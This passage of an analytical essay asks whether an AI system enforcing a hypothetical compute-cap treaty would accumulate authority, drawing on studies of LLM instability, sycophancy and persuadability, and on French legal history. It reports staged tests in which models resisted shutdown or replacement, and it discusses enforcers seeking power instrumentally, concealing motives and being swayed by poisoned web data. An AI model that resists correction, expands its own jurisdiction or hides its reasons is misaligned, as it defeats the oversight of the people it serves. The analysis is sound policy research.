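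*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises a related worry about judges who consult models. Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, asked ChatGPT about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained". Joshua Deahl, a judge in Washington, DC, used a model in an animal-cruelty case to test whether people commonly know that a long wait in a hot car harms a dog. A judge who asks a model for the ordinary meaning of a word assumes that there is one correct answer and that the model can reliably supply it. Critics have mostly attacked the second assumption, but the first is more troubling for the growth of authority, because an enforcer that chooses between two good readings and reports its choice as a fact about English hides that it has made law.

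A developer can also build a method of interpretation into the system. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) asks whether an AI agent should be a textualist, who keeps to the words of a rule, or a purposivist, who considers the rule's purpose. A textualist enforcer would probably count Belmont's jobs as three runs, while a purposivist one would probably count them as one. Arden and Belmont would therefore argue about the enforcer's design for the same reasons they would later have argued about the case.

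Models have also failed at more ordinary parts of a judge's work. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gave models the entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Experienced members of the chamber found "cardinal errors" of legal logic and procedure in the models' written judgments. One warned that the text "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Such results go out of date quickly. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. But a law exam does not test whether the losing party will accept a judgment.

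### The same question, asked again

A model can follow clear law perfectly and still be erratic where the law is unclear. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) wrote 500 hard questions, based on real cases, about which party should win. Each included the facts and both sides' arguments. They put the same question to a model several times, with temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 all sometimes chose a different party when the question was repeated.

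Those models are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent. The car accident experiment found perfect consistency, but its question had a clear answer, so the result does not show that newer models are more consistent.

The wording of a question also affects models' answers. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) asked models yes-or-no questions about the ordinary meaning of legal language, then varied the form of the question. Some models gave the same answer whatever the scenario, and none was consistent across the different forms of the question. Their agreement with human judgments was moderate at best, and strongest in the larger models trained to follow instructions.

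GPT-4o ignored a sympathetic defendant, although models can change their answers when a question is rephrased. These findings are compatible because models learn from legal texts that sympathy is not supposed to count, but not which phrasing of a close question should determine the answer.

An unstable enforcer favours whoever files more often. Suppose it accepts the broad reading of "training run" one time in ten, more or less at random. If Arden complains about seven separate incidents, the chance that at least one complaint succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52 per cent. Precedent can prevent this, but only if the first rejection binds the enforcer as firmly as an acceptance would. If only acceptances are binding, Arden can keep filing until a complaint succeeds.

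With access to the enforcer's model, or to a similar one, Arden could also test twenty drafts of a complaint in an afternoon before choosing one. It could not do this with a human judge. If each draft has an independent one-in-ten chance of winning, the chance that at least one of the twenty will win is 88 per cent. The failed drafts would not appear in the enforcer's records, so a rule about rejections would not help. Belmont could test its replies in the same way, and the advantage would then go to the state with more computing power or better access to the model.

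### Agreeing with whoever asks

Language models also tend to agree with the person asking, which researchers call *sycophancy*. A sycophantic enforcer would respond to demand even if it had no wish for power. It would extend its authority when a complainant asked it to and give authority up when someone asked for that, so its reach would depend on who was asking.

Simmel's bishop of Rome deliberately used the same habit, siding with whoever petitioned him, to gain authority. An enforcer with no ambition could gain authority the same way. If Belmont learns that the first state to complain usually wins, it will complain about Arden first, and both states will bring more cases.

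In an ordinary dispute, two parties ask for opposite things, and an enforcer cannot agree with both. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) reports an experiment built around that situation to measure how far a model's decision depends on the advocates' skill. The paper describes a tension that human judges also face. Judges must be open to changing their minds if they are to give the parties a hearing, but if they always side with the better speaker, the lawyers are in effect deciding the case.

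The experiments used 15 appellate decisions in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. A dissent suggests that competent lawyers can disagree about how the case should be decided. One set of models, the advocates, wrote arguments of varying quality for each side. Other models then judged each dispute from a summary of the facts and a selection of those arguments. The facts and the law stay the same, so if the decision changes when a stronger advocate replaces a weaker one, the cause must be either the advocacy or the judging model's instability.

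The choice of countries helps test whether knowing the law makes a model harder for clever advocates to sway. If it does, models should be hardest to sway in the American cases, because they seem to know American law better than English law, and English law better than Irish. Suttle and Lillis also changed the order of the arguments, and compared disputes between two advocates with a "bilateral" setting in which only one party tries to persuade the model.

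Such persuadability would affect how often the broad rule governs the treaty. Suppose, for illustration, that the enforcer chooses the broad reading in 70 of 100 trials when Arden has the stronger advocate, and in 40 of 100 when Belmont does. If the states challenge the narrow and broad rules equally often and Arden always has better lawyers, the broad rule governs the treaty 70 per cent of the time in the two-rule model. If Belmont always has better lawyers, the figure falls to 40 per cent, even though the enforcer is the same and has no preference between the readings.

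Suttle and Lillis cite earlier work in which larger models, and models that reason step by step before answering, were harder to persuade. But the same work suggests that models give way more easily on subjective questions than on factual ones, and whether three jobs make one run is a fairly subjective question. An enforcer might therefore resist pressure over how many operations a laboratory used but yield to it over what the treaty means, and an enforcer's authority grows through questions of meaning.

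The bilateral setting resembles a preliminary reference in which the court in effect hears only one side, as in Viscardini's staged case about football. An AI enforcer that tends to agree with the person asking would be least reliable in such a case. A treaty could require somebody, perhaps a standing official, to argue for the narrower reading when nobody else does.

Experiments built from published judgments may understate what advocates can do. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), a study of simulated jurors, criticises an earlier simulation for this. That simulation drew its case files from documents written after judges had decided the case and stated the facts conclusively, so the simulated defendants had little left to argue and often just repeated their remorse. Suttle and Lillis reduce the problem by choosing cases with dissents, which preserve the losing side's best points.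 Their summaries still present the facts as settled, though Belmont might dispute them.

Presentation can sway human judges too. Wills, who tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on simplified criminal cases, cites research in which the order of the evidence influenced even professional judges. To show that an AI enforcer would be easier to capture than a human one, a researcher would have to put the same arguments to both.

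### Does the model have anything to gain?

In *Judge AI*, GPT-4o ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, but this does not show that it would ignore its own interests. Neither outcome would have given it more power, more cases or a longer deployment, so the experiment could not have detected a preference for any of these.

An experiment could test whether an AI enforcer is biased towards expanding its own role or only towards strict limits on AI. A researcher could write pairs of disputes in which the broad and narrow readings of a rule are equally well supported. In the first version of each pair, the broad reading would give the job of inspecting data centres to the enforcer, and in the second, to national inspectors. An enforcer biased only towards strict limits will choose the broad reading equally often in both versions, while one biased towards its own role will choose it more often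 in the first.

Asking the model about its motives would not replace experiments. Posner said in his lecture that models produce plausible legal arguments, but that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions". He added that models learn from the "official story" of law, the reasoning judges publish, which omits much of what influenced them. An ambitious enforcer could therefore write the same opinion as a disinterested one.

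Developers and outside evaluators have tested models for self-interest in other settings, mostly staged ones. Some models have acted to avoid being shut down or replaced, and some agents have exceeded their authority. People who accept these observations still disagree about the causes.

One explanation is that training has given the model a lasting aim, such as staying in operation. An enforcer with such an aim would have a reason to prefer readings that made it harder to replace, so the ambition account would apply to it much as it does to a judge. Another explanation is that the model is imitating its training text, which includes many stories about machines resisting their makers, and a staged threat of shutdown may prompt it to continue the story. If so, the behaviour should fade as the situation stops resembling fiction, and a dry dispute about operation counts might never trigger it.

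The model may instead be trying only to finish its task, treating shutdown or a missing permission as an obstacle. The enforcer's instructions would then matter a great deal. An enforcer told to decide whether Belmont broke the treaty could finish the task by answering, but one told to make sure that nobody exceeds the cap would have a reason to demand more data, more inspections and more jurisdiction, even if it wanted nothing for itself. This is a version of the argument from instrumental goals, which is that power is useful for almost any purpose.

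A staged test can help separate these explanations if the evaluator changes one element at a time. Rewriting the scenario so it no longer reads like a story should make imitation less likely. Giving the model a task it can complete before the shutdown should remove the motive to finish. If the model still resists after both changes, a lasting aim becomes a more likely explanation. The method fails if the model recognises the test and behaves well for that reason.

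The parties could not rely on a model to be disinterested just because they had instructed it to be. The Institute for Law & AI says that getting an agent to reliably act as its principal intended is an unsolved technical problem. It also says that AI agents would by default lack many of the incentives that keep human officials within the law, such as fear of prison and of damage to their reputation. An enforcer without those fears might be less ambitious than a judge, but it would also lack one reason judges have to be careful.

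Even if a language model has no interests of its own, the company that develops it does. *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) argues that private interests inherently shape language models, which makes them unreliable arbiters of what words mean. Similarly, Daniel Ho of Stanford says in The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026) that people wrongly treat ChatGPT or Claude as "a lookup engine for American English", overlooking how developers train and tune them to produce a certain kind of answer. This would be a practical concern under the treaty, because the laboratories able to build an enforcer are likely to be the ones whose training runs it would judge.

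### AI in courts and arbitration

According to the University of Chicago Law School, surveys suggest that most US federal judges already use AI tools in some capacity. Newsom's question about "landscaping" arose from an insurance claim over an in-ground trampoline, and he disclosed the model's answer although it did not determine the outcome. When judges use models as aids in this way, a human judge still signs the decision and is accountable for it.

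Private arbitration may go further sooner. The American Arbitration Association, a large dispute-resolution provider, has developed an AI-driven platform intended to make decisions much faster and cheaper. Its head, Bridget McCormack, was chief justice of Michigan. Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT* describes her reviewing complaints there that lower-court judges had failed to consider key evidence or to rule on parts of a case. A system that reliably addressed every argument would remove one common reason for such complaints.

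Arbitration differs from the treaty in ways that limit what we can learn from it. Both sides usually agree to arbitration in a contract, so a business that dislikes the results can name a different arbitrator in its next contract. An award normally binds only the two parties and sets no precedent. An AI arbitrator could therefore come to hear a very large number of cases without gaining authority beyond each contract.

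Uniformity could weaken that limit. If one model decides thousands of construction disputes and always interprets a standard clause the same way, builders and their lawyers will learn that interpretation and plan around it, much as they would with a precedent. Human arbitrators who disagree with one another would not have this effect. The model's provider, like a judge paid through fees, might also be tempted to attract more cases.

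### Cases that build on one another

Authority grows over a sequence of rulings. In the experiments by Posner and Saran, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, and Suttle and Lillis, the model never has to follow its earlier rulings as precedent. These experiments therefore provide no direct evidence about whether small extensions of authority would accumulate.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes a tool that could limit such drift. A language model would learn from past cases, and a second program would learn which features led to liability. When a judge decided a new case, the system would check whether her decision fitted the trend. The proposal is for human judges, but the parties to a treaty could apply the same check to an AI enforcer.

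The check would work badly if the past cases were the enforcer's own and the system looked only for continuity. Suppose the enforcer has ruled that a laboratory must wait 90 days before resuming training from saved parameters, and each later ruling lengthens the period by 5 per cent to deal with some new trick. No single increase looks unusual next to the one before, but after 15 such rulings the period is 187 days, more than double the original. A system that followed the trend would simply predict the next increase. Comparing each ruling with the treaty and the first decision would reveal the drift.

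A researcher could study the process directly by having a model decide 200 disputes under one short treaty and follow its own earlier rulings. The side that wants broader rules would file three times as often as the other side in one set of runs, and equally often in another. Lawyers who did not know which set a ruling came from would count the obligations it added to the treaty. If obligations grew only when filing was unequal, that would favour the demand account, and the researcher could repeat the experiment with advocates of unequal skill. If they also grew when filing was equal, the model itself must be biased towards broader rules, and the paired disputes about inspections could help show whether it is biased towards its own power.

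## Would an AI enforcer with no self-interest still gain authority?

The experiments with language models did not test whether rulings build on one another, so we have to infer an answer from what we know about human courts and adjust for what an AI system would do differently. One detailed proposal for AI systems that interpret treaties has no central enforcer and leaves interpretation to the agents that must obey the treaty.

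### Agents that judge only their own conduct

In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi propose that states build AI agents that follow their government's instructions except where this would breach a designated treaty. Before accepting a goal or taking a step, an agent would look for treaty provisions that doing so might violate and consider their plausible readings. If the text was unclear, the agent could consult other legal sources or the rulings of a tribunal attached to the treaty. It would then estimate the chance of a breach and refuse if that chance exceeded an "acceptable legal risk".

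The agents could use the standard rules for reading treaties in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. An interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. She also considers the states' later agreements and how they have applied the treaty, and may turn to the negotiating records if the meaning is still ambiguous. Alternatively, the states could write their own rules of interpretation and appoint a special tribunal whose rulings the agents would follow. The tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases before any agent met them. Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge that its rulings might drift from what the states intended, and that states might then withdraw.

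If Belmont's treaty-following agent concludes that a third training job would breach the cap, it does not start the job, but its conclusion does not bind Arden. A central enforcer decides disputes between the two states, and its decisions bind both. Nobody brings disputes to a treaty-following agent, so nothing starts the cycle that Stone Sweet describes.

Such agents could still add to the law. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents could save computing power by consulting the stored reasoning of others that had faced similar situations, or by asking specialised agents that answer common legal questions. If thousands of agents relied on the same store, its contents would work much like precedent. The agents' conduct might also affect what the treaty means, because the Vienna rules treat states' practice as evidence of meaning. One agent could make tens or hundreds of thousands of recorded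 decisions a year, but whether those would count as a state's practice is an open legal question.

The limit on acceptable risk could also extend the treaty, and whoever set that limit would partly decide how far the treaty reached. Suppose agents must refuse any plan with more than a 10 per cent chance of being a breach, and they think there is a 30 per cent chance that the cap covers split jobs. They will refuse to start the third job, although they think the narrow reading is more than twice as likely to be right. If every laboratory used such agents, the laboratories would in practice follow the broad reading, even though nobody had ruled on it.

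But the agents could also miss a breach. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that each agent in a team may find its own part of a task lawful even though the combined act is not. If Belmont gave each of its three jobs to a different agent, each would see a job of 0.9 × 10^25 operations and find nothing wrong. Maas and Olasunkanmi also think states are unlikely to deploy agents that ignore their government's interests when choosing among defensible readings of a treaty. Arden's and Belmont's agents might then follow different readings, which would give both states a reason to want a central enforcer.

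However, interpreters can sometimes agree without a court. In *Convergent Flexibility*, Canfil (2026) had 450 legal professionals write opinions on whether a treaty covered a hypothetical new technology, as part of a $25,000 writing contest. The experiment varied how precise the treaty was, how novel the technology was, and whether the client was a government that wanted permission to use it. Canfil distinguishes vague rules, which have unclear boundaries, from general rules, which cover a broad category. Vague rules tend to produce conflicting readings, but general rules made the lawyers more likely to conclude that the treaty covered the new technology, even when this went against states' interests.

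The history of chemical weapons follows the same pattern. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which has about 350 words, applied to new weapons for five decades without amendment. The Chemical Weapons Convention runs to more than 200 pages, but states had to amend it to cover novichok nerve agents. A cap on "all computation that goes into a model" would similarly cover Belmont's split jobs, regardless of who interpreted it. A rule can therefore reach new cases because of how its drafters worded it, without an ambitious judge. But Canfil studied human lawyers competing for prizes, so AI agents might not converge in the same way.

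### What an enforcer without self-interest would lack

For a central enforcer, "no self-interest" could mean several things. The system might have *no wish to survive or gain power*, and so not care whether the states replaced it or gave it more to supervise. It might have *no view on outcomes*, and so not care how large a model anyone trains. Or it might have *no wish to please*, and so not favour a reading just because the state in front of it had asked for it.

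A system can have one of these qualities without the others. A model might accept being switched off and still think the world needs strict limits on AI. It would resemble Robert Lecourt, whose commitment to effective government did not depend on gaining power for judges. Another model might have no opinion about AI and no interest in power but tend to agree with whoever complains, as language models often do. Its authority would grow or shrink depending on the requests it received. Both models would pass a test for power-seeking, although either could expand the treaty.

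A system with no view on outcomes is especially hard to build because the Vienna rules require an interpreter to consider the treaty's purpose. If only one of two readings lets the treaty have its proper effect, the principle of effectiveness requires the interpreter to choose that reading. The treaty between Arden and Belmont exists to limit training, so this principle will often favour the broad reading of "training run". An enforcer that applied the rules faithfully could lean the same way in case after case without preferring any result.

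This is an inference from the rules, but it matters for the dispute between the two accounts. Stone Sweet had to assume that the European court wanted more supranational governance to explain why its authority expanded. An AI enforcer could get a similar aim from the treaty's statement of purpose. Drafters could partly offset this by giving the treaty a second purpose, such as leaving laboratories free to do research below the cap. The enforcer would then have to weigh the two purposes and would be less likely to choose the broad reading.

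An enforcer that lacked all three motives would also have no role interest unless its designers added one. They could instruct it to consider whether both states would obey a ruling and keep using the enforcer. That would give it a reason for restraint, but also an interest in its own standing.

### Running the cycle without an interest

Suppose Arden and Belmont appoint an enforcer with none of these motives and no such instruction. The table follows the training-run dispute through Stone Sweet's cycle. He wrote about human adjudicators, so the last column is an inference from his model.

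| Stage | What happens | Does the enforcer need an interest? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The treaty caps each "training run" | No |
| Referral | Arden complains about Belmont's three jobs | No, but the states must think a ruling is worth having |
| Decision | The enforcer decides how to count the jobs | Not to decide, but perhaps to stay within what both states will accept |
| Reasons | It explains its answer by a general rule | No, an instruction is enough |
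| New dealings | Laboratories plan around the rule and find the next unclear case | No |

Lack of self-interest could even help at the referral stage, since Simmel thought that choosing an arbitrator takes a lot of trust. If Arden and Belmont could verify that the enforcer had nothing to gain, they might send it disputes that neither would send to the other's judges. Otherwise, they would have little reason to trust a system that a company or government had built.

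An enforcer's self-interest matters most when it decides a case. In the earlier dispute over how long a laboratory must wait before further training counts as a new run, Belmont would obey a ruling of up to 120 days and Arden would accept 60 days or more. A judge who wanted both states to return would choose a figure between 60 and 120 days. An enforcer that looked only at the treaty and the evidence might conclude that 180 days was the best answer and rule accordingly. Belmont would then refuse to comply or try to get rid of the enforcer.

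The designers could give the AI a rule in place of self-interest, such as always choosing a figure between the states' two proposals. But Belmont proposed one day and Arden a year, so that rule would allow 180 days. A better rule would need an estimate of what each state would really tolerate, and both would have an incentive to understate it. Human judges face such bluffing too, but with an AI, a state could rehearse its bluff on a copy first.

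An enforcer doesn't need self-interest to give reasons for its decisions, but an AI system could give too many. A judge with a full docket has to limit how much she writes, whereas a language model can write a hundred pages in minutes, answering every argument. Each answer may suggest a new rule or a new complaint. The enforcer would be writing this much only because somebody had told it to be thorough. The states could restrain it by having it decide only what the case requires and by giving the rest of its opinion no legal effect.

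### Caseload and the body of rulings

The enforcer's *caseload* would very probably grow. Suppose Arden thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of winning a dispute worth $1 million, an expected gain of $300,000. It will drop the matter if bringing the case costs $500,000, but will file if an AI enforcer and AI lawyers reduce the cost to $5,000. At that cost and those odds, any dispute worth more than about $17,000 is worth bringing.

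The number of formal complaints could still fall. If laboratories can ask a copy of the enforcer about a plan before carrying it out, they will avoid many breaches, and states will settle disputes whose result they already know. But each answer the copy gives is an interpretation of the treaty, so a researcher who counted only complaints would think the enforcer was losing importance even while laboratories consulted it every day.

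The *body of rulings* depends more on how the states design the enforcer. They could tell it to decide every case from the treaty alone and deny it access to its earlier decisions, which a human judge could not forget so completely. Laboratories would still keep copies, though, and if the system kept giving the same answers, they would rely on them as if they were binding. Investment tribunals built up precedent even though they had no duty to follow earlier awards. So the body of rulings would probably grow even without official precedent, as long as the enforcer was consistent.

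Replacing the model could interrupt this. Maas and Olasunkanmi ask how a treaty could keep agents aligned with it across successive generations of a model, and a central enforcer would raise the same problem. A new model might interpret "training run" differently from the old one, much as a court might if all its judges were replaced at once. Developers could try to prevent that by training the new model on the old rulings, but those rulings would then become part of how it interpreted the treaty, and the states could no longer remove them just by deleting a file.

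### Would the enforcer's reach grow?

*Reach* is harder to predict, but it might grow because complaints are one-sided. A complainant asks the enforcer to find a breach, which is easier under a broader rule. A laboratory that thinks a rule is too broad usually has to either obey it or break it and defend itself. Narrow rules would then be challenged more often than broad ones, and in the two-rule model that imbalance is enough to make broad rules more common even if the enforcer has no preference between them. The states could reduce the imbalance by letting a government or laboratory ask for a narrower reading without first risking a violation.

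The imbalance could also favor the laboratories, which have more money than most people who want limits on AI and would appear before the enforcer repeatedly. Like Galanter's repeat players, they could choose to fight the cases most likely to set narrow precedents. The treaty's scope would then shrink, again without any self-interest on the enforcer's part.

States could also try to influence the enforcer outside the case. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite research on the Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably in part to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated its false narratives at least a third of the time. A state could flood the internet with commentary that supports its reading of a treaty. The enforcer's lack of self-interest would not protect it against this, but restricting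 it to authenticated legal documents might.

A stronger reason to expect growth is that copies of the enforcer could apply a ruling everywhere at once. Human courts depend on other people to carry out their decisions, as the Colombian alcohol dispute showed. Suppose copies of the AI enforcer approve every large training job in both states. If the enforcer ruled on Monday that three jobs count as one run, its copies could stop a laboratory's next job on Tuesday. Governments would lose the time they usually have to notice an expansive ruling and decide how to respond.

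Fear of an override, which restrains some judges, would not restrain this enforcer either. If the best argument supported a sweeping duty to report saved parameters, the enforcer would announce that duty even if both governments were certain to reverse it. Its formal authority might grow quickly and then collapse once the governments reversed its decisions.

The states could instead tell an AI enforcer not to fill gaps, and to answer "the treaty does not settle this" whenever two readings were about equally good. That reply would favor Belmont. Canfil describes the principle in international law that states may do whatever no rule prohibits, and under that principle Belmont could keep splitting its runs while the question stayed open. The enforcer would gain no authority, but the treaty would cover a smaller share of training each time a laboratory found another way around it.

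The states could instead tell the enforcer always to choose the reading that imposed fewer duties on the accused state. A human judge who did this for twenty years would face criticism from scholars and from the states that kept losing, and she might eventually make an exception in a case that troubled her. A reliable AI system would treat the ten-thousandth case like the first. Current language models may not be reliable enough for this, because their answers change with the wording of a question.

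Designers could use these options to limit the growth of an enforcer's reach, but somebody would have to choose to do so. Arden wants a treaty that laboratories cannot evade and might refuse to sign one whose enforcer always read it narrowly. If the states left the method of interpretation open or adopted the Vienna rules, one-sided complaints and the treaty's stated purpose would both push towards broader readings. The enforcer's authority would therefore probably expand under an ordinary mandate and grow little under a deliberately narrow one, though this is an inference.

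### Could the enforcer need authority to do its job?

According to the argument from instrumental goals, an enforcer that does not want power for its own sake might still seek it to achieve its other goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a sufficiently capable system would tend to protect itself, acquire resources and resist changes to its goals, unless its designers took care to prevent this. His example was a robot built only to play chess, which would resist being switched off because it could not win games while off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014).

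An enforcer told to keep breaches of the treaty as rare as possible would have a reason to seek more inspections. If Arden and Belmont abolished it, it would also have a reason to find fault with the document that did so, because it would expect more breaches in its absence. It would value neither inspections nor its own existence for their own sake, but in disputes over its own powers it would behave like a judge who wanted power, so the ambition account would still predict its rulings well.

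Designers could respond by giving the enforcer a bounded task, such as deciding one complaint by a fixed date, on the evidence the states have submitted, and then stopping. A broader jurisdiction next year would not help it finish that task. Treaty-following agents have a similar advantage, because they treat the treaty as a limit on their own actions. That limit gives them no reason to gain power over other agents, whereas a goal of minimising everybody's breaches would.

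Bostrom anticipated this kind of reply. He imagined a system whose goal was to make exactly one million paperclips. Because it could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly, it might keep acquiring resources to check. An enforcer that had to decide complaints correctly could likewise keep demanding evidence to raise its confidence from 99 per cent to 99.9.

Courts partly solve this problem by placing the burden of proof on one side, closing the record at some point and deciding on what they have. An enforcer with the same rules would have to judge only whether the evidence before it met a set standard. It would not need certainty, and requesting more inspections would fall outside its task. But getting a system to adopt exactly that goal is difficult. Maas and Olasunkanmi note that designers still struggle to make AI systems reliably obey any particular set of constraints.

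The argument from instrumental goals is also stronger for some systems than for others, because it assumes a system that compares possible futures and picks the one that best serves its goal. A language model that receives a file, writes a decision and keeps no memory of it has little opportunity to plan for its own future. An agent that monitors data centres for years, and whose operators judge it by the number of breaches, has much more. The states could therefore reduce the risk by using separate systems to decide disputes and to prevent breaches.

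The states could also bar the enforcer from ruling on its own powers. An enforcer told to uphold the treaty should uphold the clause that lets the states amend it, so a faithful one would accept a valid override. But someone has to decide whether an override is valid, and that should not be an enforcer with any reason to keep operating. A small panel of human judges could decide those cases, which would probably be few.

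### Limiting the demand for rulings

Limits on the enforcer's goals would not stop growth in its authority that comes from the parties. To stop that growth, Arden and Belmont would need to control which questions reached the enforcer or how long its answers stayed in force.

*Access rules* are the most direct method. The states could allow unlimited complaints about facts, such as whether a job exceeded 10^25 operations, but let each government raise only two questions of interpretation a year. This would prevent one side from winning by filing far more often, but it would equalise the challenges only if both sides used their full allowance. Somebody would also have to decide which questions were about facts. A limit would also leave some real breaches unanswered. If laboratories invented five new ways to avoid the cap in a year, Arden would have to ignore three.

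The French Constitutional Council's history shows how rules limiting access can fail. Once politicians had let the opposition refer laws to the Council, each opposition party had an interest in keeping that access. A laboratory or government that expected to be the next complainant might similarly press for wider access to an AI enforcer.

With *expiring precedents*, a ruling would lapse after a fixed time unless both states confirmed it. Suppose the enforcer's rulings add four obligations a year. Without expiry, there would be 80 after twenty years, but if each ruling lasted five years, the total would level off at 20. Expiry also changes who benefits from deadlock, because a state that likes a ruling can no longer preserve it just by refusing to sign an override and has to persuade the other state to confirm it.

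A human court that reconsiders a question after five years may have new judges, but the same AI system, given the same treaty and arguments, may repeat its answer the day after a rule expires. Expiry would then accomplish little unless the treaty also barred the enforcer from reinstating a lapsed rule without the states' approval. Five-year rules would also make it harder for laboratories to plan long research programmes.

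The third method, *returning open questions to the parties*, seems the most faithful to what they agreed. The enforcer would decide whether a job broke a clear rule, but it would ask Arden and Belmont if the meaning of "training run" was in doubt. France tried something very similar during its revolution.

### France's experiment with returning questions

Under the French monarchy, courts of appeal sometimes struck down royal laws they thought violated the kingdom's fundamental laws. Carpentier, in *Constitutionally conforming interpretation in France*, explains that the revolutionaries considered this incompatible with democracy and with a judge's proper role. They set out to keep judges out of lawmaking. Stone Sweet, in *Why Europe rejected American judicial review*, says they imagined the judge as a virtual "slave of the legislature".

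In 1790 the National Assembly created the *référé législatif*, which let judges who found the law doubtful or silent ask the legislature what to do. A new national court, the Tribunal de cassation, could quash judgments that violated the law and send the case to another court. If it had quashed two judgments in the same case and a third court still ruled the same way, a reference to the legislature was compulsory, and the legislature had to interpret the law.

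A single reference could create considerable work for the legislature. *Rapport fait par Jacqueminot*, written for a special commission, runs to 39 pages and deals with one reference from the Tribunal de cassation about several articles of a law of 1794.

The voluntary references ended first. In 1801 Portalis, one of the drafters of the French Civil Code, complained that courts had been sending people to the legislature whenever the courts found the law missing or obscure. The Tribunal de cassation had treated this as a denial of justice. Portalis argued that legislators who intervened in a live dispute could be misled as easily as judges. He also thought a judge's discretion was less dangerous than a legislator's, because a higher court could correct a judge and the law could punish his misconduct, while the legislature answered to nobody. He wanted judges to study an obscure law more deeply,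 and to turn to custom or fairness when there was no law.

The Code adopted his view. Under Article 4, from March 1803, a judge who refuses to decide because the law is silent, obscure or insufficient can be prosecuted (Criminocorpus, *Le Code civil*, 2023). The change did not come from any general trust in judges, since there was visible hostility towards them in the debates over this part of the Code (Hauser, *Le juge et la loi*, 2005).

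Compulsory references lasted longer. *Interprétation des lois*, a Belgian bill of 1864 from the Chambre des Représentants, traces their history. From 1800, the full Tribunal de cassation had to consider the question after a second appeal on the same grounds, and a law of 1807 required an official interpretation only if yet another court disagreed with the tribunal. In 1828 France let the last appeal court decide the point of law for itself, but this allowed a lower court to overrule the highest one. France had begun by denying judges the power to interpret laws, but in 1837 it replaced the 1828 rule with one that made the highest court's ruling on a point of law binding after a second appeal.

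In 1844 Belgium's government gave three reasons for wanting to abandon the compulsory references it had adopted in 1832. Cases were suspended while the legislature considered them, and on some questions justice had stopped completely. When the legislature settled a question in a pending lawsuit in which the state had an interest, the state was both judge and party. And the three branches of the legislature had to agree on an answer after courts, whose job was to settle such questions, had failed to agree. French legislators may have had other reasons. Belgium's parliament, which evidently had little time for questions of interpretation, never debated the 1844 bill or a similar one of 1856, and both lapsed when elections intervened.

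All three problems would be worse for Arden and Belmont. If complaints were easy to file and produced 200 open questions a year, and the two governments settled twelve of them each year, 940 would be waiting after five years. AI systems could help draft the answers, but the main obstacle would be getting both states to agree, because they would be parties to nearly every dispute. Belmont would have no reason to settle the meaning of "training run" if its laboratories could keep splitting jobs in the meantime, and Arden would have no reason to hurry if the treaty suspended those jobs until there was an answer.

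The French episode is also good evidence for the demand account. Few lawmakers have distrusted judges more than the revolutionaries did, yet within fifty years they and their successors had handed interpretation back to the courts because somebody had to decide the cases. Judicial ambition may have contributed, since the Tribunal de cassation discouraged voluntary references. But the tribunal had a less selfish reason to discourage them, because people were waiting for judgments. Two states with a short treaty might find it easier to keep interpretation for themselves, since France had a whole legal system to interpret.

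More recent experience suggests that reserving a role in interpretation for member states might not stop an enforcer from gaining authority. The World Trade Organization's founding agreement reserved such a role for a body of member states' representatives, but Maas and Olasunkanmi point out that the organization's panels and Appellate Body came to play a large part in interpreting the agreement. Although the members could answer open questions themselves, disputes kept reaching the panels, which had to decide them.

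A deadline might make the method workable. The enforcer would send each open question to Arden and Belmont, and if they didn't answer within 90 days, it would decide the case itself, without setting a precedent. But a state that expected to like the enforcer's answer could let the 90 days pass. If that happened often, laboratories would start to plan around the enforcer's provisional answers, and the states would have to agree on a rule to replace them.
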